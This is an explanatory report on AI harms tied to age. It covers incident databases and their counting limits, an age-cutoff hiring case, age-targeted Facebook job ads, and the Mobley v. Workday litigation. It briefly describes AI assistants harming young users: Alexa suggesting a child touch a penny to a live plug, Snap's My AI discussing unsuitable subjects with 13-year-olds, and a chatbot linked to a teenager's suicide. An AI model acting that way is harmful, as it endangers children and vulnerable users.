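# Age-based harms from AI systems: documented cases involving older people and children

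## What is an age-based harm from an AI system, and how many are on record?

An age-based harm from an AI system is one that happens to someone at least partly because of their age. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, which recruits online tutors, used application software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over based on their birth dates. In 2021, when a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for a challenge, it told her to touch a penny to a live plug.

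The hiring software used age and Alexa's answer ignored it, but in both cases a person of a different age, with everything else unchanged, would have come to less harm or none. The birth-date rule would have let through a 30-year-old with the same CV, and most adults would have ignored Alexa's suggestion about the penny. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots answer older users, applies a similar test. It counts a risk as specific to older people only if the same exchange would be materially less risky for a typical younger adult. A request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark meets the test, because a fall is more likely and more serious for someone who is already unsteady.

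### How age enters

Age can get into a harm by five routes.

- *Direct use of age*: a rule or model takes a person's age or birth date as an input, as the tutoring company's software allegedly did.
- *Age proxy*: a piece of data reveals age without stating it. A recruiter who filters on graduation year has a fair idea of every applicant's age without asking.
- *Unequal error*: a system makes mistakes more often for one age group than for another, as when face recognition software confuses two children more often than two adults.
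- *Age-blind design*: a product built for adults in general reaches children or frail older people, and nobody has adapted it to them. Alexa's penny belongs here. So does My AI, a chatbot that Snap put into Snapchat in 2023 and that discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, an example from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*.
- *Age-concentrated exposure*: an organisation applies a system mainly to one age group, so its faults fall on that group even if it never uses age. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore took a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

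Some cases fit these categories only loosely. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls in the pictures never used the app themselves, but age-blind design is still the nearest description, since nobody had adapted the tool to the possibility that the person in the photograph was a child. Fraud in which a criminal plays a cloned voice to an 80-year-old is also hard to classify. The software works the same way whatever the victim's age, but the criminal selects the victim, so this is deliberate age-concentrated exposure.

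Discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as age, from *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A birth-date cut-off is disparate treatment because it is explicitly based on age. A requirement that applicants have graduated within the last five years doesn't mention age but would exclude nearly everyone over 40, so it would usually be challenged as disparate impact. If the employer chose the five-year limit to keep older people out, it is disparate treatment. US federal law recognises both for older workers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that employees can sue over impact alone, although the employer has a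 defence if the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

Neither concept fits the penny case well, because the fault was that Alexa gave the girl the same answer it would have given an adult. Age-blind design harms people by treating them the same as everyone else when their age calls for different treatment, so complaints about it tend to fall under product safety, negligence or consumer protection. A count of discrimination cases will therefore miss most harms to children.

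### What the AI Incident Database holds

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system's behaviour is linked to harm or near-harm. Several organisations keep public lists of these incidents. One is the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. It opened in November 2020 and was inspired by aviation, where shared accident records have helped prevent repeat failures.

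Aviation has investigators, however, while the database depends mostly on news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how reports are added. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review it and file it under an incident. An incident may rest on one article or on as many as 58. An alleged harm or near harm is enough for inclusion, and the contributor needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred. An entry therefore shows that somebody published an allegation, not that a court or regulator has confirmed it. Most incidents have no public investigation to consult.

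Someone has to read and code each incident before a list like this can be used to answer a question about age. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, did so for part of the database. Under its scheme, an incident counts as an AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue that annotators could link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The annotators recorded the sector, the system's degree of autonomy, deaths and injuries, and whether the system was AI. They could answer "maybe" to the last question for borderline automated rules, which could reasonably include a birth-date cut-off.

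*CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the AI Incident Database's field definitions, covers age in two fields. One covers different treatment based on a protected characteristic, including age, and annotators were to answer yes only if they had clear evidence of it, not because they expected it. The other covers incidents that disproportionately targeted or affected a minor, meaning a person under 18. CSET separated the two because US federal law protects older people from age discrimination but does not treat minors as a protected class.

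In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, annotators found differential treatment by race in 43 incidents, by sex in 21 and by age in 8. Age was as common a basis as geography, and less common than national origin, disability, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity, and financial means. Among incidents that meet CSET's own definition of AI harm, the figures for race, sex and age fall to 37, 18 and 7. An earlier round of coding, the database's *CSETv0*, covered about 100 incidents and produced a similar order, with 23 for race, 13 for sex and 5 for age.

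These figures cover only the incidents that CSET classified, somewhere between 16 and 22 per cent of the database as of March 2026. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 classified incidents when the database held more than 750. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work ended. The counts differ, possibly because some annotations never went online. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), citing an MIT tracker.

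Eight incidents are about 3 or 4 per cent of the coded sample. This low share does not mean that AI systems rarely discriminate by age. Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET report, that the sample was neither random nor representative of the database even at the time. The coding also stopped in mid-2024, so it leaves out incidents added to the database later, including nearly all the lawsuits over companion chatbots.

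No one has since filled the gap by hand. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the database hosts several classification schemes and that none of them covers every incident in practice. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* covers more by using a language model to rate every incident in the database on 13 kinds of harm. These include child sexual exploitation and abuse, which MIT added to a list based on CSET's. MIT advises readers to treat the resulting patterns as indicative, because the model's ratings sometimes differ from expert opinion and the incident reports are voluntary.

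### The 1,331 incidents involving children

A much larger count now exists for children. In 2026, Jiao and colleagues, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, released a collection of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one minor, and be reported in enough detail to code. The team excluded duplicates and speculation without an observed event.

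Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 (86 per cent) came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 141 from a repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, summarise each one, and merge similar ones. An incident can therefore be listed without an editor having read the story. The OECD does not verify the articles and expects the monitor to hold only a subset of all incidents.

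The Texas team did its own coding by hand. Two members gave every incident three labels: one harm to the individual child, one harm to the wider population, and one primary failure, meaning the mechanism closest to the harm. They settled disagreements by discussion. To see how far the labels depended on who was reading, the team compared the coders' independent judgements on a random 150 incidents, using Krippendorff's alpha:

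α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of about 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Harm categories scored 0.73 and failures 0.67. By convention, scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions and scores from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones, so the failure labels barely qualify for tentative conclusions. Agreement on a yes-or-no flag for worst-case harm was weaker still, at 0.58 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa.

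The largest category of individual harm was representation, dignity and social identity, with 475 incidents. Almost all of these were sexual, with 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation, which together make up a third of the whole collection. Psychological harm came next with 409 incidents, mainly compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), deteriorating health (66) and exposure to toxic content (62). Loss of autonomy (135), physical harm (85) and privacy (75) followed, and smaller categories accounted for another 40. The reports on the remaining 112 incidents had too little detail for the coders to assign an individual harm.

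The failures fell into four families.

| Family of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest failure within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: how people situate, govern and use a system | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leakage of private data |

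My AI's conversations with 13-year-olds are a typical violation of contextual norms, because the model worked as built but was deployed in an app full of teenagers. The deployment family includes two other sizeable groups, which are breaches of regulation or governance rules (227) and designs that encourage over-reliance or present a machine as something like a person (146). Jiao and colleagues infer from this spread that testing models in isolation will miss much of what goes wrong for children.

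The coders had most trouble telling a violation of norms from a breach of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair belongs to a single family, so family totals such as the 59 per cent are more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 would suggest. Confusion between the deployment and misuse families is a bigger concern. The coders classed the primary failure in the Almendralejo case as malicious use, which seems right. Yet across the 447 sexual incidents they chose violation of contextual norms 138 times and malicious use only 100 times. If a fair number of those 138 also involved someone setting out to make sexual images of a child, a different team might have classed them as misuse, making the deployment family noticeably smaller.

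The boundaries between the harm categories are also blurry. The codebook lists the Alexa penny incident under psychological harm, but lists a toy that tells a child to touch electrical components under physical harm. The death by suicide of a 14-year-old after months with a Character.AI chatbot is coded as physical harm, because the team coded the outcome and left the psychological part to the failure label. The handcuffing of a student near Baltimore counts as a loss of autonomy, since nobody was injured. Each of these choices is defensible, but they mean that the 409 psychological incidents and the 85 physical ones should not be treated as cleanly separate groups.

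### Why the counts are not rates

Calculating a rate of harm requires a denominator, such as the number of children who used chatbots in a year or the number of applicants a screening program handled. No incident database has one. The calculation also requires a count of all the harmful events, or of a known fraction of them, and the databases fall even further short of that requirement.

Hoffmann points out that a database built on press reports over-represents incidents that attract attention or relate to a current debate. Nearly all the cases in the children's collection came from English-language news, legal and regulatory sources, and its compilers did not record the country of each case, so the collection cannot be used to generalize about children worldwide.

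The number of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers, including a dense cluster from Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of fake videos around an election prompted a search back through the local press. The cluster resulted from that search, not from Kosovo becoming unusually dangerous.

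The number of harms on record also depends on what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues use this case to show that the same events can be counted as a single incident or as one for every family. Sidhu and colleagues still list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. The OECD's monitor can overcount because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit that runs for two years could be counted several times. Jiao and colleagues removed the duplicates they found but warn that related events may remain as separate entries.

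Trends should be read with the same suspicion. The children's collection contains few incidents until the mid-2010s, then a sharp rise from about 2020 and a faster one after 2022. Some of that increase is surely real, because image generators and companion chatbots barely existed before. But AI news in general has also grown, and the OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of it even as they attract more attention.

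*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that underreporting is so widespread that even a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is plausible for totals, but it doesn't help with comparisons, because some harms are underreported more than others. A fake nude that circulates round a school produces victims, angry parents and often a police file. When a teenager gradually stops seeing friends in favour of a chatbot, there is no single event to report, and Jiao and colleagues expect dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble to be badly under-counted for that reason. Sexualisation leads their table because such cases come to light, and they cannot tell whether it outweighs dependency in children's lives. The data include only what reporters, litigants, regulators and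 companies passed on, and no child's own account.

Discrimination is also hard to detect, because a rejected applicant seldom learns how a screening program treated anyone else and the employer has no reason to disclose it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse made up 61 per cent and unreliable output 27 per cent. Few involved bias, probably because companies don't disclose such failures. Much of the harm automated systems do to older workers would be of this kind, which is another reason to distrust CSET's figure of eight.

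### Older people

No collection of cases involving older people appears to match the scale of the children's one. The closest is a set of 25 documented cases of AI harm to older adults, which Fan and colleagues analysed to build a list of risks for testing chatbots. They took the cases from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and news reports, and also drew on 1,000 posts from an elder care forum and six earlier studies. They did not aim to count every case, but they mention recurring patterns, such as financial exploitation through chatbots and medical emergencies after AI health advice.

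Age-based harms are hard to count partly because of how incidents are classified. CSET's scheme has a field for children, MIT's tracker has a harm category for them, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* includes child safety as a theme. Older people tend to be placed in broader groups. When Richards and colleagues sorted victims in the AI Incident Database, they put older targets of scammers in a class of vulnerable individuals, together with people harmed because they were poor. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in Atherton's roundup, with 27 of the 148 new entries. One title mentions an Ontario senior and a cryptocurrency fraud of nearly $1 million, but most of the others give no age, so a researcher would have to read the original articles to find out how many of the victims were old.

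Comparing 25 with 1,331 exaggerates the gap, because most of the children's incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which Fan and colleagues did not use. Both teams searched AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which contributed 188 of the children's cases. Even comparing 25 with 188 is a poor guide to which group suffers more, because the children's team tried to collect every case it could, while Fan and colleagues needed only enough examples to write a list of risks.

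## Have hiring systems rejected people because they were older?

The clearest case involves iTutorGroup, a unit of the Chinese insurer Ping An that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age.

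One applicant found the rule by applying twice. HR Dive, a trade publication on personnel management, describes her experience from the agency's complaint. She gave her real birth date and the software rejected her at once. About a day later she sent in identical information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. This was in effect a controlled experiment with one subject. Only her age had changed, so her qualifications can't explain the different answer. (Researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models, as the next section describes.)

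She complained to the EEOC, which sued the company in May 2022 after failing to reach an agreement with it, according to the case history at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The two sides settled in August 2023. Claims Journal (2023) reported that iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but would pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. There were more than 200 of them, so the average payment was less than $1,825. The company also agreed to adopt anti-discrimination policies, train its staff and invite the people it had allegedly rejected in March and April 2020 to apply again, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The invitation may have been worth little, since the EEOC said in its announcement that iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

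The company settled, so no court ruled on the facts. The allegation is still unusually strong because it describes a fixed rule and two applications that differed only in birth date.

Lawyers disagree about whether this was an AI case. Greenberg Traurig called it the EEOC's first workplace AI settlement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the agency had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI. The disagreement is probably about whether software as simple as two birth-date thresholds counts as AI.

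### Job advertisements on Facebook

An employer can also shut older people out before anyone applies. In December 2017 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that dozens of employers, including Verizon, Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had limited job advertisements on Facebook to users in certain age groups. Verizon aimed one at people aged 25 to 36. The reporters could tell because Facebook let users look up why they were seeing an advertisement, including the age range it targeted.

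A Facebook vice-president defended age targeting as an accepted way to recruit when employers used it responsibly, and compared it to advertising in magazines or on television programmes with a young or an old audience. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a 58-year-old can buy a magazine for young people and answer an advertisement in it, but had no way of seeing Verizon's advertisement on Facebook.

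This practice used age directly, as iTutorGroup did, but it was even harder for the people affected to notice. Someone who never learns of a vacancy has no rejection to complain about or test with a second application.

In March 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights organisations and the Communications Workers of America, a trade union. It paid just under $5 million and agreed to build a separate channel for job, housing and credit advertisements in the United States, where advertisers could not select an audience by age, sex or postcode. Facebook's own software still decided which eligible users saw each advertisement.

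In July 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven of the employers, including Capital One and the investment firm Edward Jones, had broken the law by keeping women, older workers or both from seeing their job advertisements. Such a finding carries more weight than an allegation because it follows an investigation, but it isn't a court judgment. The agency then negotiates with the employer, and a lawsuit may follow if the negotiations fail.

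### What US law says about age in hiring

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) applies to employers with 20 or more staff. It forbids them from refusing to hire people because of age and from publishing job notices that express an age preference. An employer can defend an explicit age limit by showing that age is a genuine requirement of the job, but it rarely is. A birth-date cut-off for online tutors is therefore an easy case under the ADEA if the tutors are employees rather than independent contractors. The EEOC argued that iTutorGroup's tutors were employees because the company closely controlled how they worked.

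Most hiring software has no age cut-off. If it disadvantages older people, it does so through other information, and applicants have to rely on disparate impact claims. Whether applicants can bring these claims over age is unsettled. The plaintiffs in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the 2005 ruling that opened the way to such claims, were serving police officers. The the relevant provision makes it unlawful for an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that harms an individual's opportunities or status as an employee because of age, and applicants are not yet the employer's employees.

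Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with its full bench, have rejected applicants' impact claims on that ground. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (Eleventh Circuit, 2016), the company's recruiters had instructions to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (Seventh Circuit, 2019), a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job with a limit of seven years' experience. Both courts read the words about employees literally. They also noted that Congress had added applicants to the equivalent provision on race and sex in 1972, but not to the age provision.

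The dissenting judges pointed out that the same provision protects "any individual", and argued that it would be odd for a law passed largely to help older people find work to leave out job-seekers. Both readings are reasonable. For now, an applicant in Florida or Illinois can sue under the ADEA over a deliberate age limit but not over a neutral-looking screen that has the same effect. The largest case over age and hiring software is in a federal court in California, which is in neither circuit, so their rulings do not bind that court.

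### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He says the tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he says his graduation year could reveal his age. Four other people over 40 supported him, saying they had submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews.

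A hundred rejections are weak evidence of bias without a comparison. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the Dayton radio station BIN 1340, draws on Reuters to report that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness on the number of applications and offers. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance, independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But few people's chances are average. Among people with a 2 per cent chance at each job, because the jobs are popular or the match is poor, 13 in 100 would be rejected every time. With so many applicants, many people of every age will have had Mobley's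 experience by bad luck alone. To show bias, the plaintiffs need to know how the software scored older and younger applicants for the same jobs.

### What the three features compute

The plaintiffs challenge three features. The best documented is Candidate Skills Match, which employers can choose to switch on. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's evidence on how it works.

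1. It reads the job posting and extracts the skills the employer wants.
2. It reads the application or CV and extracts the applicant's skills.
3. It works out how far the second list matches the first.
4. It reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or else as "pending" or "unable to score".

Workday gained the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, when it acquired HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits an open position. Fetch suggests people, including past applicants, to recruiters with a job to fill. An older person could lose out under Fetch without applying for the job, much as with the Facebook advertisements.

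None of these descriptions includes a birth date. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and that the company does not train it to use or even identify race, age or disability. Workday also said its tools do not make hiring decisions and its customers keep full control.

Even if all of that is accurate, it rebuts only the claim that the system uses age directly. Suppose an employer lists five programming tools that universities began teaching in 2018. A skills matcher without any age data will still tend to score recent graduates higher. That might be lawful if the job requires those tools, but hard to justify otherwise. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so a young workforce leads it to favor young applicants. Workday disputes this.

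### Can the maker of the software be liable?

The ADEA regulates employers and employment agencies. Workday is neither in the ordinary sense, since it wasn't filling the jobs Mobley applied for, and its first defence was that the Act doesn't cover software vendors.

Judge Rita Lin, who has the case, ruled on this in July 2024. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted the argument that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, since the ADEA's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that these customers had handed Workday part of a job they traditionally did themselves, deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward (law firm Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

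Judge Lin limited the theory by comparing Workday with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview those above a cut-off, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible. Likewise, Workday would not be liable for carrying out a filter that the employer alone had chosen. It can be liable only where its own AI takes part in the decision. On this view, if a vendor merely ran a birth-date rule like iTutorGroup's for a customer, the employer would be liable and the vendor would not.

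The judge also dismissed the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. That left the disparate impact claim, which requires the plaintiffs to identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity against the protected group, and show that the practice caused it.

### How 15,000 people joined

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which, unlike a class action, includes only people who choose to join. Anyone aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and Workday's AI had denied them an "employment recommendation". She counted an applicant as denied a recommendation if the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

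Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group of applicants denied a recommendation had no members. Judge Lin replied that an applicant with a "low" skills match could count as having been denied one. She left it to the parties to work out whether applicants with a "fair" or "good" match should count too.

Workday also argued that its customers use the features in too many different ways to be grouped together, and that the applicants had very different qualifications. The judge rejected both arguments. She reasoned that an overall disparity can exist even if some employers show none, and that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen to someone who isn't the best candidate. Qualifications might matter later, in deciding damages. Workday warned that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected during the period and that notices could go to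 hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that people should not be denied notice because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

The ruling provides very little evidence about whether the software is biased. At this stage a judge decides roughly whether the allegations are plausible, and if they are, the only consequence is that potential members receive a notice. That July, Judge Lin also let in applicants screened by HiredScore's features, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported, although Workday had bought HiredScore a year after Mobley sued.

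### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued, as the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held, that the ADEA does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. It added that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover them. The same California district court had ruled in applicants' favour on this point in 2017, in a case against the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Workday said that decision could no longer stand after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to a federal agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous.

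Judge Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March. According to HR Dive (2026), she noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed amendments, and that the 2017 decision hadn't depended on deference to an agency. *Loper Bright* also lets judges follow an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the ADEA covers applicants.

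Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, thought the ruling changed very little. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she argues that applicants have brought such claims for years and guesses that Workday's strategy is to fight everything and delay. Her view fairly describes the law in northern California, but it understates the strength of Workday's argument, which two full appeals courts had already accepted and which could still succeed on appeal in this case.

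Workday asked for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, before the rest of the case was over. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Judge Lin refused in July because an appeal at that point would not bring the litigation closer to its end. Workday can raise the issue again after a final judgment. If it wins then, the federal age claim fails, however strong the evidence of disparity.

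The plaintiffs also brought claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March Judge Lin dismissed those claims because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs rewrote it to say that Workday designs, runs and controls its screening tools from its California headquarters, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that state law can apply to a tool run from California even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. They add that Workday is directly responsible for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The ruling also means that the state age claim would not automatically end if the plaintiffs lost on the ADEA question in the Ninth Circuit.

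An order of 29 May attracted less notice but may matter more to the outcome. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. She held that the tests were confidential legal advice because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. She also held that the applicant data belonged to the customers and that Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

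Judge Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, because the company uses the same tools for its own hiring. The standard report, known as the EEO-1, counts employees by race and sex but not by age.

### Workday's case against the group

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Unlike the collective, a class can include people who have done nothing to join. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. In one, Workday opposed the classes, and in the other it asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. The filings contain only Workday's arguments, and the court has made no findings on them.

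Workday argues first that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the AI features, so someone could apply through Workday without being scored by Candidate Skills Match. This argument could make the group much smaller, but it doesn't affect the claims of people the software did score, and applicants have no obvious way of knowing whether it scored them. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, what score an applicant received.

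The second point is more damaging. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages, and also declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. If that is right, the plaintiffs have no statistical evidence on two of the three things they must prove about age, nearly four years into the case. Their claim could still succeed without birth dates. In 2025 Judge Lin thought it fair to infer that graduation years and work histories would often be available as substitutes, though she was discussing how to find people to notify, not how to prove bias.

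Workday's third argument compares employers that had enabled a challenged feature with employers that had not. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe applications to 112 of the former and nearly 500 of the latter, and the outcome at both was rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference. The statements come from people who joined the case because employers kept rejecting them, so their outcomes were likely to look similar at both sets of employers. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at each set.

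Workday also says that two different firms built the three features and trained them on different data, and that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. Judge Lin gave little weight to similar arguments in 2025, but she was applying the lenient early standard and said Workday could raise them again with evidence. The standard is now much stricter. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually, which few could afford to do over a job they didn't get.

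As of early December 2026, then, no court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage older applicants, and none has found that they don't.

### What an age analysis would measure

The usual starting point is the selection-rate ratio, which is the share of one group that passes a screen divided by the share of a comparison group that passes. The figures below are invented.

| Age group | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to under-40s |
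|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| 40 to 54 | 500 | 165 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 55 and over | 500 | 75 | 15% | 0.50 |
| Everyone 40 and over | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 0.80 |

People aged 55 and over pass half as often as people under 40. But the ADEA protects everyone aged 40 and over, and people aged 40 to 54 pass slightly more often than those under 40. If an analyst pools everyone aged 40 and over, the ratio of their pass rate to that of people under 40 is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, which obscures much of the harm to people aged 55 and over.

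Under the four-fifths rule, set out in 1978 guidelines, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A pooled ratio of exactly 0.80 just meets that threshold, so an employer who ran only this check would see nothing wrong.

The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for race, sex and ethnic group, and their guidelines expressly exclude the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). Employers and software vendors who apply the rule to age are using it for something it wasn't designed to measure. It suits age poorly because age is continuous, so the result depends on where the analyst draws the line. iTutorGroup's cutoff is an extreme example. It rejected every woman of 55 but had no effect on women of 54, so with enough applicants in their forties, a comparison of everyone 40 and over with younger applicants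 could have shown an acceptable ratio.

The four-fifths test is also only a rule of thumb, and courts consider statistical significance as well. With 2,000 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 30 and 24 per cent only about one time in 400, so the pooled difference is statistically significant even though it passes the four-fifths test.

Whether a 57-year-old can bring a claim based on the 0.50 figure depends on the court. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed workers in their fifties to compare themselves with everyone younger, including colleagues in their forties. Three other appeals courts had earlier refused such comparisons, partly because they worried that plaintiffs could keep redrawing the age band until they found a disparity. The Workday collective includes everyone aged 40 and over. If the plaintiffs obtain ages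 and their expert analyzes the whole collective as one group, harm confined to the oldest applicants could look small or not show up.

### Who enforces the law now

Early on, the EEOC filed a brief urging Judge Lin to let Mobley's case proceed. The brief relied on EEOC guidance about measuring adverse impact in AI tools, which the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

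In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency to reopen her sex discrimination complaint, which it had dropped. Maatman and colleagues recount that a federal judge dismissed her suit in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of cases, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

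The EEOC no longer pursues disparate-impact claims like Mobley's, though it could still bring the iTutorGroup case today because a birth-date cut-off is disparate treatment. Applicants can still sue privately, but without the agency's power to demand an employer's records, and the plaintiffs' difficulty against Workday is that they lack such records.

Some states are moving the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect, and a Connecticut act, SB 5, that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May. Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool. The rule covers any technology that turns personal data into a score, ranking or recommendation that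 is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, under a law that a later section examines.

Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because employers were already responsible for their selection methods, whoever built them, and blaming the software was never a promising defence. The provision also does not settle how far a vendor like Workday is liable. The act's later requirements could be more useful to rejected applicants. From 1 October 2027, employers must give notice of an automated tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. An applicant in Connecticut should then be able to find out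 whether a tool like Candidate Skills Match was involved, which Workday says most of the 15,000 people in the collective cannot show.

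## Do language models favour younger job candidates?

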